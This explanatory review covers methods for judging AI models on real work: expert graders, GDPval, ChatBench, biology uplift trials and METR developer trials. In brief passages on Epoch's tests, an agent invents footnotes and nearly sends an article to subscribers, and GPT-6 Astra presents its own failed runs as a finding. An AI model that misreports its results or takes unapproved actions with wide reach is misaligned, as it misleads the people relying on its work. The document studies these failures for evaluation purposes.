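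The later study's more lenient rule about tests would not have made any of these 15 patches acceptable, because each had at least three of the five problems and would still have had at least two. The reviewers were not maintainers of the projects, which is partly why the group later recruited maintainers.

The researchers also estimated how long each patch would take to fix. A passing patch needed about 26 minutes of work, a third of the time the original developers had spent on the task, so it might still be a useful starting point for a programmer. These were rough estimates by people who had not written the original solutions.

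### Epoch's tests of its own work

Software projects have unusually explicit standards for accepting work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tried a similar evaluation with office work by giving models tasks that its own staff do. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho started with three of his own tasks and counted each one as done only if he would want to use the result.

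Ho first asked Claude Code, a programming agent, to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from those of the original, and it lacked a feature for comparing settings. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, copied the text of an article into the publishing platform Substack but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho noticed this risk only because he was watching the agent work, which a grader who sees just the finished page can't do.

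For the remaining task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article about a survey of AI forecasts. Its first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey's questions and explained the results with unsupported claims. Ho gave it about forty comments over two rounds, as colleagues would for him. The model added graphs and links but introduced new problems, and Ho decided he would rather rewrite the piece from scratch. So feedback does not always make a rejected draft acceptable, although this was one article with one judge. Ho thought AI would reach a 50% chance of success on each of the three tasks between late 2027 and early 2029.

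Epoch followed this with a larger set of tasks in October. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, with about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

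Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric on average. The rubric lists what Epoch would expect of an employee's work, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to a model. At 65%, Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

An average over rubric items can hide how serious a failure is. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget (the amount of text they could generate) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. GPT-6 Astra may have met many other criteria, such as running the code and writing up the results clearly, but a reader who trusted the write-up would have learned something false.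 Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style, but this failure was much less dangerous because anybody looking at the chart could see what was wrong.

Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% on the rubric does not mean a model is 65% of the way to automating the work, since models may be meeting the easier criteria first. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out. The best models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

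Epoch removed the basic chart task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is good evidence that the graders were not simply determined to find fault. But if Epoch drops tasks as models master them, its average score will cover only the tasks that remain difficult, so the average could stay flat for years while AI takes over more and more of the organisation's work.

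### Level on benchmarks, 17 points apart at work

Epoch also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, so readers can directly compare benchmark and work scores from the same organisation. In October, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the index by 169 to 166, but the two models tied on the work tasks.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported November results for six recent models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra's 65%, yet the two scored about the same on the index, so their index scores would have been almost no help to someone choosing between them for work like Epoch's.

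The way the index combines different subjects may partly explain this. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores of the earlier pair. Astra led overall and set a record in maths, but Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering by 167 to 164. Epoch's staff write a lot of code and prove few theorems, so a software score might have been a better guide for them than the overall index, as the weighting example with models A and B would suggest.

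A small set of tasks can also produce a large gap by chance, since one good or bad attempt at a long task could account for a noticeable part of the difference. On 11 tasks like October's, a 17-point lead could mean that one model was somewhat better at everything, or that it was 47 points better on four tasks and no better on the other seven. A buyer would decide differently in these two cases. Epoch's tasks are also suited to Epoch's own work, so a hospital or a law firm would have to write its own.

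### Forty-four occupations, graded head to head

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers many more professions. Its 44 occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within those sectors, the researchers chose the highest-earning occupations that consist mainly of digital work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done, and at least three human reviewers checked each task. Each task consists of a request and any files it requires, and would take a professional seven hours on average.

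For a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation, other professionals in the same field compared an AI model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. They ranked the two pieces rather than deciding whether each was good enough, so every judgement includes a human baseline. A grader who is unusually strict about formatting will be strict with both pieces, so no later adjustment for strictness is necessary.

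Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the experts would score above 50%, so Claude Opus 4.1 was slightly further from parity than its score suggests. If 10% of comparisons were ties, an equally good model would win 45% and score 55%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts, according to Epoch AI.

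The graders' explanations are more useful than the ranking for deciding how to use these models. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 often failed to deliver a promised document or ignored the data they were given. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares, which disappeared when the researchers added instructions to check the layout. The new instructions, which also covered accuracy and wordiness, raised its success rate by five percentage points, so users could close part of the gap that experts had found between GPT-5 and professionals by writing a better prompt.

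Ho argues that GDPval has failed as an early indicator of automation, because models caught up with the experts while the effect on the economy remained small. He blames the need for benchmarks to run automatically, which favours neat, self-contained tasks. That explanation fits GDPval less well than most benchmarks, because people did its main grading, but its tasks are still self-contained, as Brand and Burnham noted. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the prompt gave less context. Their tasks also leave out work that depends on talking to colleagues or using a company's own software, so the expert grades do not show how well models do such work.

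Results from the Remote Labor Index, which uses complete freelance projects, show how much the choice of tasks and standard matters. In early results from Scale AI, a company that helps to run the index, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, while models from about the same time came close to parity on GDPval. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% were below the standard a client would accept from a professional, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, including cut-off videos and empty folders. A simple automatic check for problems such as empty folders could have spared reviewers some of that work.

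### From an acceptable draft to time saved

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what their results could mean for a professional's time. In one scenario, an expert tries the model once, reviews its work, and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. If the task takes h hours, trying the model and reviewing its work takes r hours, and the model succeeds with probability w, the expected time is

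r + (1 − w) × h

This is less than h when the success rate w is greater than r ÷ h. For a seven-hour task with one hour of review and a success rate of 47.6%, it comes to 1 + 0.524 × 7, or about 4.7 hours, so a model that fails more often than it succeeds could still save a third of the expert's time.

The formula shows why review time matters as much as quality. If checking took four hours, the expert would lose time by using the same model, with an expected total of about 7.7 hours. The formula also assumes that the expert notices every bad result. A quick review could easily miss a mistake like GPT-6 Astra's token budget, which would then cause problems later. The GDPval figures are projections from graded work, not measurements of people at their jobs, and the slowdown among experienced programmers is a reason not to treat the figures as a forecast.

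### When experts disagree

Two GDPval graders who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time. This sounds poor for people with long experience in the same occupation, but a panel can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose that there are no ties and that each expert independently gives the verdict most experts would give with probability p. Two of them agree if both give that verdict or neither does:

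p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

This makes p about 0.82. The majority verdict of three such experts would match the wider profession about 92% of the time. GDPval had three people grade each piece of work and collected three attempts per task from each model. That gives nine judgements per model on each of 220 tasks, and their average is fairly reliable even though any single judgement is not. But each comparison took over an hour, so grading one model separately would take about 2,000 hours, though graders could save time by ranking several models' work together.

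The maintainer study had less protection against the taste of individual reviewers. Only scikit-learn had two reviewers, and they divided the patches between them rather than both reviewing the same ones. Sphinx and pytest each had one reviewer, whose taste had to represent the whole project's. The study has hundreds of patches but only four reviewers, and its confidence intervals account for variation among the patches, not for how much the result might have changed with four other maintainers. The result can be interpreted only because the same four people also reviewed the human patches.

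Adding more graders cannot settle every case. Wang and colleagues could not reach a verdict on most of the suspicious patches they inspected, because the original issue could be read in more than one way. Disagreement over such a task may be due as much to its ambiguity as to the graders' judgment. A benchmark with a fixed answer would still give a definite result, but only because its makers had already chosen one reading.

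### The habits of a trade

Adding more experts reduces the effect of random disagreement, but not of habits that their whole profession shares. Open-source maintainers, for example, insist on documentation and a uniform style because they look after code for years with help from strangers. Both stdlib-js and hypothesis are large, mature projects with stricter requirements than most. A scientist who needs to run a script once might accept a patch that the maintainers of these projects would send back.

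Professionals may also recognise and dislike the style of AI writing. GDPval removed model names from files but did not change the content, and it concedes that graders could still have guessed where some of it came from. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Ho knew he was grading a model's work, because he had set the tasks and given the model his comments. He was also judging whether AI could do his own job, which might make any grader stricter.

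Expert verdicts are more useful when the experts also record why they rejected something. With the maintainers' reasons, a reader who cares only whether code works can set aside the complaints about style, which would narrow the gap between tests and experts. A bank that expects to maintain its software for twenty years has reason to take those complaints seriously. Professional standards can also change. As agents write and review more of the code, maintainers may care less whether people can read it easily, and they would then accept more patches even if the models had not improved.

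## Trials comparing an assistant alone with people using it

Expert graders judge finished work, but they don't see whether an assistant would have helped somebody else produce it. Researchers can test this by comparing two scores on the same questions. The assistant-alone score is the model's accuracy when it gets the full question and answers without a person. The person-with-assistant score is the accuracy of people who answer with the model's help. If the assistant-alone score reliably predicted the person-with-assistant score, trials with people would add little to a benchmark.

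### Turning exam questions into conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made this comparison with 396 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that AI companies have widely used to report their models' abilities. The questions covered maths at three levels, conceptual physics and moral reasoning. The researchers tested two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much weaker Llama-3.1-8b.

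Each model first answered every question alone, 50 times, under two scoring methods. In the letter-only method, which public leaderboards often use, the model had to reply with a single letter. In the free-text method, the researchers gave the model the question and the options without further instructions, then used GPT-4o to extract the final answer from its free-text reply.

Chang and colleagues then recruited 650 people online. Each person answered three questions alone and nine more with an unnamed chatbot, which ran on one of the two models, chosen at random. Some people could use the chatbot immediately, while others had to give their own answer first. Participants earned five dollars, plus ten cents for each correct answer. They had to send the chatbot at least one message per question and couldn't copy and paste the question, but could otherwise use the chatbot as they wished. The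 researchers disabled pasting partly to prevent cheating with other tools, and partly because people with a real question usually don't have it written down.

This table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column covers people who could use the chatbot immediately.

| Model and subject | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | People alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
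| GPT-4o, elementary maths | 74 | 99 | 78 | 92 |
| GPT-4o, high school maths | 49 | 85 | 41 | 70 |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 44 | 73 | 28 | 52 |
| GPT-4o, physics | 96 | 97 | 55 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, moral reasoning | 80 | 72 | 73 | 79 |
| Llama, elementary maths | 43 | 88 | 81 | 86 |
| Llama, high school maths | 30 | 64 | 45 | 62 |
| Llama, college maths | 30 | 41 | 40 | 46 |
| Llama, physics | 57 | 62 | 46 | 67 |
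| Llama, moral reasoning | 31 | 49 | 79 | 72 |

### How well the model's own score predicted the result

Letter-only scores differed from the person-with-assistant scores by 21 percentage points on average, and free-text scores by 10. Much of the error in letter-only scores, the usual kind of benchmark score, therefore came from the answer format, which is easy to change. A model that must reply with one letter can't work through a calculation first, as a chatbot normally can.

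However, the improvement came almost entirely from Llama. GPT-4o's average error, calculated from the table, was about 12 points with either method. Letter-only scores were too low in maths and too high in physics, while free-text scores were too high in every subject except moral reasoning.

The gap between the two models was also much smaller when people used them. Their average free-text scores were 25 points apart, but the difference fell to 9 points among people who could use the chatbot immediately and 5 points among those who answered first. GPT-4o stayed ahead in all five subjects in the immediate-access group, so the benchmark ranked the models correctly but greatly exaggerated the difference. The size of the gap matters because, as Chang and colleagues point out, a firm might prefer a small model that runs on its own devices if its users would do only slightly worse with it. With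 just two models, though, the study can't show how often the ranking itself would change.

Averages for a whole subject also don't show which questions go wrong. The correlation between the free-text score and the person-with-assistant score on individual questions was only about 0.45, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Noise from the limited number of human answers per question explains little of this shortfall. When the researchers simulated users whose chance of success on each question was exactly the model's free-text accuracy, with as many answers per question as in the real study, the correlations were between 0.88 and 0.94.

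Combining the model's score with the score of people working alone improved the prediction only somewhat, to a correlation of 0.63 for people with immediate access and 0.55 for those who answered first.

### Where the conversations gained and lost accuracy

A benchmark assumes that the user asks the whole question, the model answers it, and the user accepts the answer. Only 34% of the conversations went like this. That figure is approximate because the researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to classify the conversations.

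To find out how people lost accuracy, Chang and colleagues took questions that a model working alone had answered correctly in all 50 attempts, and looked at the conversations in which people still got them wrong. In 36% of the more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o, the model gave the right answer and the person chose a different one. In 43% the model never gave a clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. People usually did not open with a close rewording of the question, and often asked a related but different one or left out information the model needed.

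One of the maths questions, for example, asks which of four numbers could not have been rounded to 500. Someone might type "what rounds to 500 to the nearest hundred?" and get a perfectly good explanation that never mentions the four options. The model has made no mistake, but the user still has to do the last step and may get it wrong. (The message is invented, but the question is real.)

People also correctly answered some questions that the model alone got right less than 10% of the time. In nearly half of these conversations (49% for GPT-4o and 43% for Llama), the model had given the right answer. Apparently the person's wording sometimes worked better than the exam's. In other cases people rejected a wrong answer, especially from Llama, which made more mistakes for them to notice. Some of these correct answers must have been luck, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter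 of the time.

Together, these effects explain why the gap between the models shrank. GPT-4o was right so often that an incomplete question could usually only lower its accuracy, while Llama had less accuracy to lose and made more errors that people could correct.

People using GPT-4o did worse than the model alone, but much better than they did without it. Among people who answered before using a chatbot, the two chatbots corrected 54% of wrong answers and turned only 10% of right answers into wrong ones. Llama's results on moral reasoning show why a trial needs all three scores. People using Llama scored 72%, which was 23 points higher than the model alone but lower than the 79% scored by people without help. If the trial had not tested people without help, Llama would seem to have helped. The 7-point difference was not statistically significant, so Llama may not have harmed people's performance,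 but there is no sign that it improved it.

Because participants could not paste text, the losses are more relevant to people who have to describe a problem in their own words than to people who can paste it in. An employee who pastes a customer's email into a chatbot gives it the full text, much as the free-text method does.

### Did people improve on GPT-4o or hold it back?

Two papers from November 2026 reanalysed the ChatBench data and reached apparently opposite conclusions. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, while people using it were right 85.1% of the time. People using Llama were right about as often as Llama alone. The paper covers only people who answered before consulting the assistant, and only cases where the assistant recommended a definite answer. It therefore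 leaves out the vague replies that caused many of the losses in Chang and colleagues' analysis, and mostly measures whether people knew when to trust a clear recommendation.

People often trusted GPT-4o too little. When it disagreed with their first answer, they followed it 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues describe this choice as weighing two pieces of evidence, each measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong. They estimate that people gave the assistant's evidence only 0.285 of the weight it deserved.

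Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the assistant, which is right 88% of the time, disagrees with the user. If their evidence is independent, the user should keep their own answer only if they are more than 88% sure of it. With the reduced weight, they keep it whenever their confidence p satisfies

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) > 0.285 × ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12) ≈ 0.57

which means whenever they are more than about 64% sure. Anyone between 64% and 88% sure would wrongly overrule the assistant.

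A user and an assistant may both rely on the same evidence, such as a textbook rule, so their agreement can mean less than it seems to. A user who overlooks this counts that evidence twice. In theory, a weak assistant that mostly repeats what its user already knows could even make that user less accurate. The overlap in ChatBench was small, so lack of trust mattered more there than double counting.

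Telling people to trust assistants more would not always help. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the person's answer and the model's using only the person's stated confidence and the model's accuracy on the question. It followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than real people, who could read the model's reasoning and spot its mistakes.

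Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, conclude instead that people with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. They put the model's own accuracy at 71%, which matches its average score over all 396 questions when it answered with only a letter. Its average free-text score, for which it could write out its reasoning, is about 87%. People with immediate access to GPT-4o scored about 78%, which is 7 points above the letter-only score and 9 points below the free-text score. The free-text score is the fairer comparison, because the chatbot that people used could reply at length.

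Their findings about differences between people don't depend on that choice. Skill at answering questions alone was only moderately correlated with skill at answering them with an assistant (0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone), so the best solo performers were not always the best users. People who took more account of what information the model had when writing their messages also got better replies. Language models rated the messages, and people weren't randomly assigned to write this way, so the link may not be causal. Still, a company that tested an assistant only with its most knowledgeable staff could easily misjudge how well everyone else would do with it.

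### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

ChatBench's questions are short, and a model can supply the whole answer. Many real tasks take weeks and include work that a chatbot can't do for its user. Governments and AI companies have a particular reason to study such tasks in biology, because they worry that assistants could give untrained people dangerous skills. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But o3 was tested alone, so its score doesn't show what a beginner could do with its help.

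Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised controlled trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them all a four-hour course on using language models. They then randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to a group that could use the internet but no AI tools. Participants worked independently in a laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours.

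To guard against bias, the researchers registered the main outcome, completing all three core tasks, in advance and had the results assessed by staff who did not know which group had produced them. They also counted people who dropped out as not having finished, which kept the random assignment intact.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of finishing by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half, so it does not prove that models made no difference.

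The interval is wide because only nine people finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and 153 people would have been enough to detect that difference. At the completion rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as they had.

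Other measures favoured the models. On one core task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without them, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded at it about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group completed the step. These 21 results overlap as evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. An analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers devised this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered.

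Subject experts and experienced forecasters overestimated both how many novices would finish without models and how much the models would help. They had predicted that 12% would finish without models and 27% with them.

Hong and colleagues suggest reasons why the models' strong benchmark scores did not carry over to people using them. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Poor use of the models may have contributed, since 40% of the people who had them never uploaded an image for advice. However, people who used the models more did not succeed more often on the one task with enough successes to analyse, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed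 the gap.

### Biology tasks on a computer

Models helped novices much more in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026). It used eight sets of computer-based biology problems, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered many written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills typically did one long task each under one of these two conditions. The models were from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial and included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

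Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, so people with models were right roughly three and a half times as often. The paper describes this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. The effect is still large, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1.

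People with models did better on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, the two groups scored about the same. Everyone had received the main scientific paper they needed for that task, and the researchers suspect this removed much of the advantage of having a model, because people no longer had to find the information. The prompt also accidentally left out a required section, so the result is hard to interpret.

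As with GPT-4o in ChatBench, people often did worse than the models they were using. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with models scored 25%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which assisted novices scored 28% and the best model 21%. But a few participants found questions from that exam online, so the novices' higher score may not mean that they used the models well.

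A more general weakness is that only ten people answered all the written questions, so their habits could have heavily influenced the results, however many answers each person gave. Some participants had also evaluated language models or written prompts for them before, and probably used the models better than a beginner would.

### How the choice of outcome changes the answer

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares these two trials and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This is plausible because on a computer task, the model can often produce the answer itself, and the user only has to recognise it and pass it on. In a laboratory, the user still has to carry out even perfect advice by hand.

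The trials also defined success differently. The computer-based trial gave credit for each task, while the main outcome of the laboratory trial counted only people who completed all three core tasks. A rule like that can hide even a large benefit. If the computer-based trial had counted only people who got three questions out of three right, and each answer were independent, accuracies of 5% and 17% would have become success rates of about 0.01% and 0.5%. With 77 people in each group, probably nobody would have succeeded in either, and the trial would have found no benefit from the same help.

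The best evidence on this point comes from within the laboratory trial, because the people and the models stay the same and only the measure changes. The group with models did slightly worse on completion but better on how far people got. Which result matters depends on the decision. Someone assessing whether untrained people could finish dangerous work needs to know about completion, while a teacher choosing a tool for beginners might care more about how quickly they get past the first obstacles. Half-finished work can also be worthless, so researchers shouldn't switch to measuring partial progress simply because it is easier to detect.

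An outcome can be too easy as well as too hard. GPT-4o alone got 99% of the elementary maths questions right, and people using it got 92%, so a better model could hardly have scored higher alone. Any further gain would have had to come from how people used it.

### What the age of the models means

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b are now more than two years old, and the models in both biology trials date from 2025. Current models are far more accurate, so the accuracy figures don't apply to them. The problems people had using the older models may persist. In Riedl and Weidmann's analysis, when people using the more accurate model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, its advice was correct in most cases. Greater accuracy alone would not prevent those errors. A model that asked for missing information might prevent some of the others, but we can't tell from ChatBench how often current models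 do this.

Evidence from 2026 models is scarce. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a biosecurity exercise. Those with AI assistance scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, although no plan was fully workable. This suggests models can now help experts as well as novices, but the task was a written one, so it doesn't show whether the laboratory result would be different today. The review comparing the two biology trials, published in September 2026, still relies on the 2025 trial for its evidence on novices in the laboratory.

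Such trials are slow compared with the release of new models. A researcher who helped run the laboratory trial writes in METR's account that preparing and running it took four people more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of two major biology benchmarks, $0.4 million and $2.9 million. The main obstacle was finding people able to organise it.

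The same account warns that a trial may understate what a model makes possible, because participants may be slow to learn to use it well and other developers may need months to build better tools around it. It proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies use in between. Testing several models in one trial would also help, since most costs are fixed and adding a model is fairly simple once participants are in place.

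## Trials of experienced developers, and what users believe about their own gains

The participants in ChatBench and the biology trials worked on tasks that researchers set. People who use an assistant in their jobs mostly work on their own tasks, in a field they know well. In early 2025 METR, the group that later asked maintainers to review AI patches, ran a trial under conditions much closer to those of everyday work.

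### Sixteen developers and 246 of their own tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial of 16 developers who had contributed to their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were mature, had strict quality standards, and averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues to work on and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each issue to be done either with AI allowed or without generative AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tools they liked, or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

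Other field studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase by writing wordier code or splitting the work into smaller pieces. Fixing the tasks in advance largely avoids this problem. The developers also submitted their work to the project's usual review, and the time they reported included making any changes that reviewers requested.

The researchers measured the effect of AI as

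change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

and estimated it at +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the estimate adjusts for that. The table shows what each group expected or believed, and what that would mean for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

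| | Change in time with AI | Minutes for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | −39% | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% | 62 |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% | 76 |
| The developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would be long. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6 in both conditions. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and hours of using the tools barely corrected this.

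### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings of 74 tasks to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the assistant's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then discarded all the changes and solved it by hand.

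The researchers examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: overconfidence in AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of the code, unreliable output, and the assistant's lack of access to knowledge that contributors have never written down. The slowdown was greater on the kinds of task that developers knew best. This part of the analysis is speculative because it divides a small dataset into smaller groups.

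If the developers wanted to finish quickly, any explanation of the slowdown probably has to include overconfidence. They could stop using AI whenever they liked, so if they had known it was slowing them down, they should have been at least as fast as without it.

The result doesn't show that AI slowed most programmers, even in early 2025. Becker and colleagues think AI could have sped up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. In an earlier experiment, programmers were 56% faster with AI, but their task was to write a very basic web server, the kind of program that probably appears many times in a model's training data.

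*modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, an outside reanalysis, estimates how much the result might change if the trial were repeated with other people and tasks. One trial can't show this, so the reanalysis borrows the typical variation between studies from collections of medical and economic trials. On that assumption, a repeat could find anything from 55% less time to 193% more, though the width of this range depends heavily on the borrowed figures, and drug trials are a loose guide to coding tools. The reanalysis puts the probability that the average effect across such studies was a slowdown at 66–79%. The estimate for the developers METR studied hardly changed.

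### The follow-up and the people missing from it

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a larger group of 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the data.

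Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. One participant compared working that way to crossing a city on foot when used to taking an Uber. People who expect the most from AI have the strongest reason to decline, and if they are even partly right, the trial loses the developers AI helps most.

Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each without AI and 1.8 hours with it, and the other two take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total time for all ten from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer withheld the two long tasks, the measured saving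 would be only 10%.

Lower pay probably made both problems worse. METR had cut it from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without their tools. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but the study design can't separate their effect from that of lower pay.

Random assignment doesn't correct any of this, because the selection happens first. The comparison is still fair for the tasks that developers submitted, but it doesn't cover the rest. Tasks abandoned after assignment are a bigger problem, because they make the two groups different. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the remaining tasks made working without AI look faster than it was. The laboratory trial in biology could count dropouts as not having finished,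 but an unfinished task has no completion time to average.

Developers who used AI agents also had trouble reporting their hours, because they often worked on something else while an agent was running. Counting the whole wait would have overstated the time the task took. Some developers said the quality of their finished work differed between conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote, so even accurate times might not be for equivalent work.

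These problems make METR's case about the direction of the bias fairly convincing, but its size is much harder to estimate. METR says the selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but also that the missing developers may be the ones of most interest. Its belief that AI now speeds developers up more than in early 2025 is based partly on conversations with participants, and the first trial gave good reason to distrust what participants say about their own speedup.

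*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blog post, used the published data to look for larger gains. AI saved 6% of the time across the whole sample, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. Their forecasts therefore seem to have been somewhat informative, though the gain was still modest. The developer with the largest estimated speedup saved 25%. These figures exclude tasks and developers that never entered the trial.

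### Six alternative designs

METR lists six other ways to study productivity. It names the main drawbacks of questionnaires and of assigning each developer to a single condition. Most of the other drawbacks follow from how the studies are designed.

| Design | What it would repair | What it would worsen or miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | Refusals and withheld tasks | Long projects and gradual learning |
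| Data from ordinary work | Nobody has to give up AI | No random assignment |
| Questionnaires | People who refuse to work without AI can still answer | People misjudge their own gains |
| The same set task for everyone | Developers cannot withhold tasks | The task may not resemble their own work |
| Tests of agents working alone | No need to recruit developers | The person's contribution |
| Assigning each developer to AI or no AI for all tasks | Some of the selection of tasks | More refusals and less precise results |

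The last design can lose a lot of precision, because a few unusually fast programmers in the same group could look like an effect of AI.

METR has since run a pilot with a set task, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The researchers randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Everybody had an assistant, as in the A/B tests that companies run on live products, so nobody had to refuse to work without one. But the pilot doesn't measure either model's advantage over no AI, and it covers only one task, which is unusually well suited to measurement.

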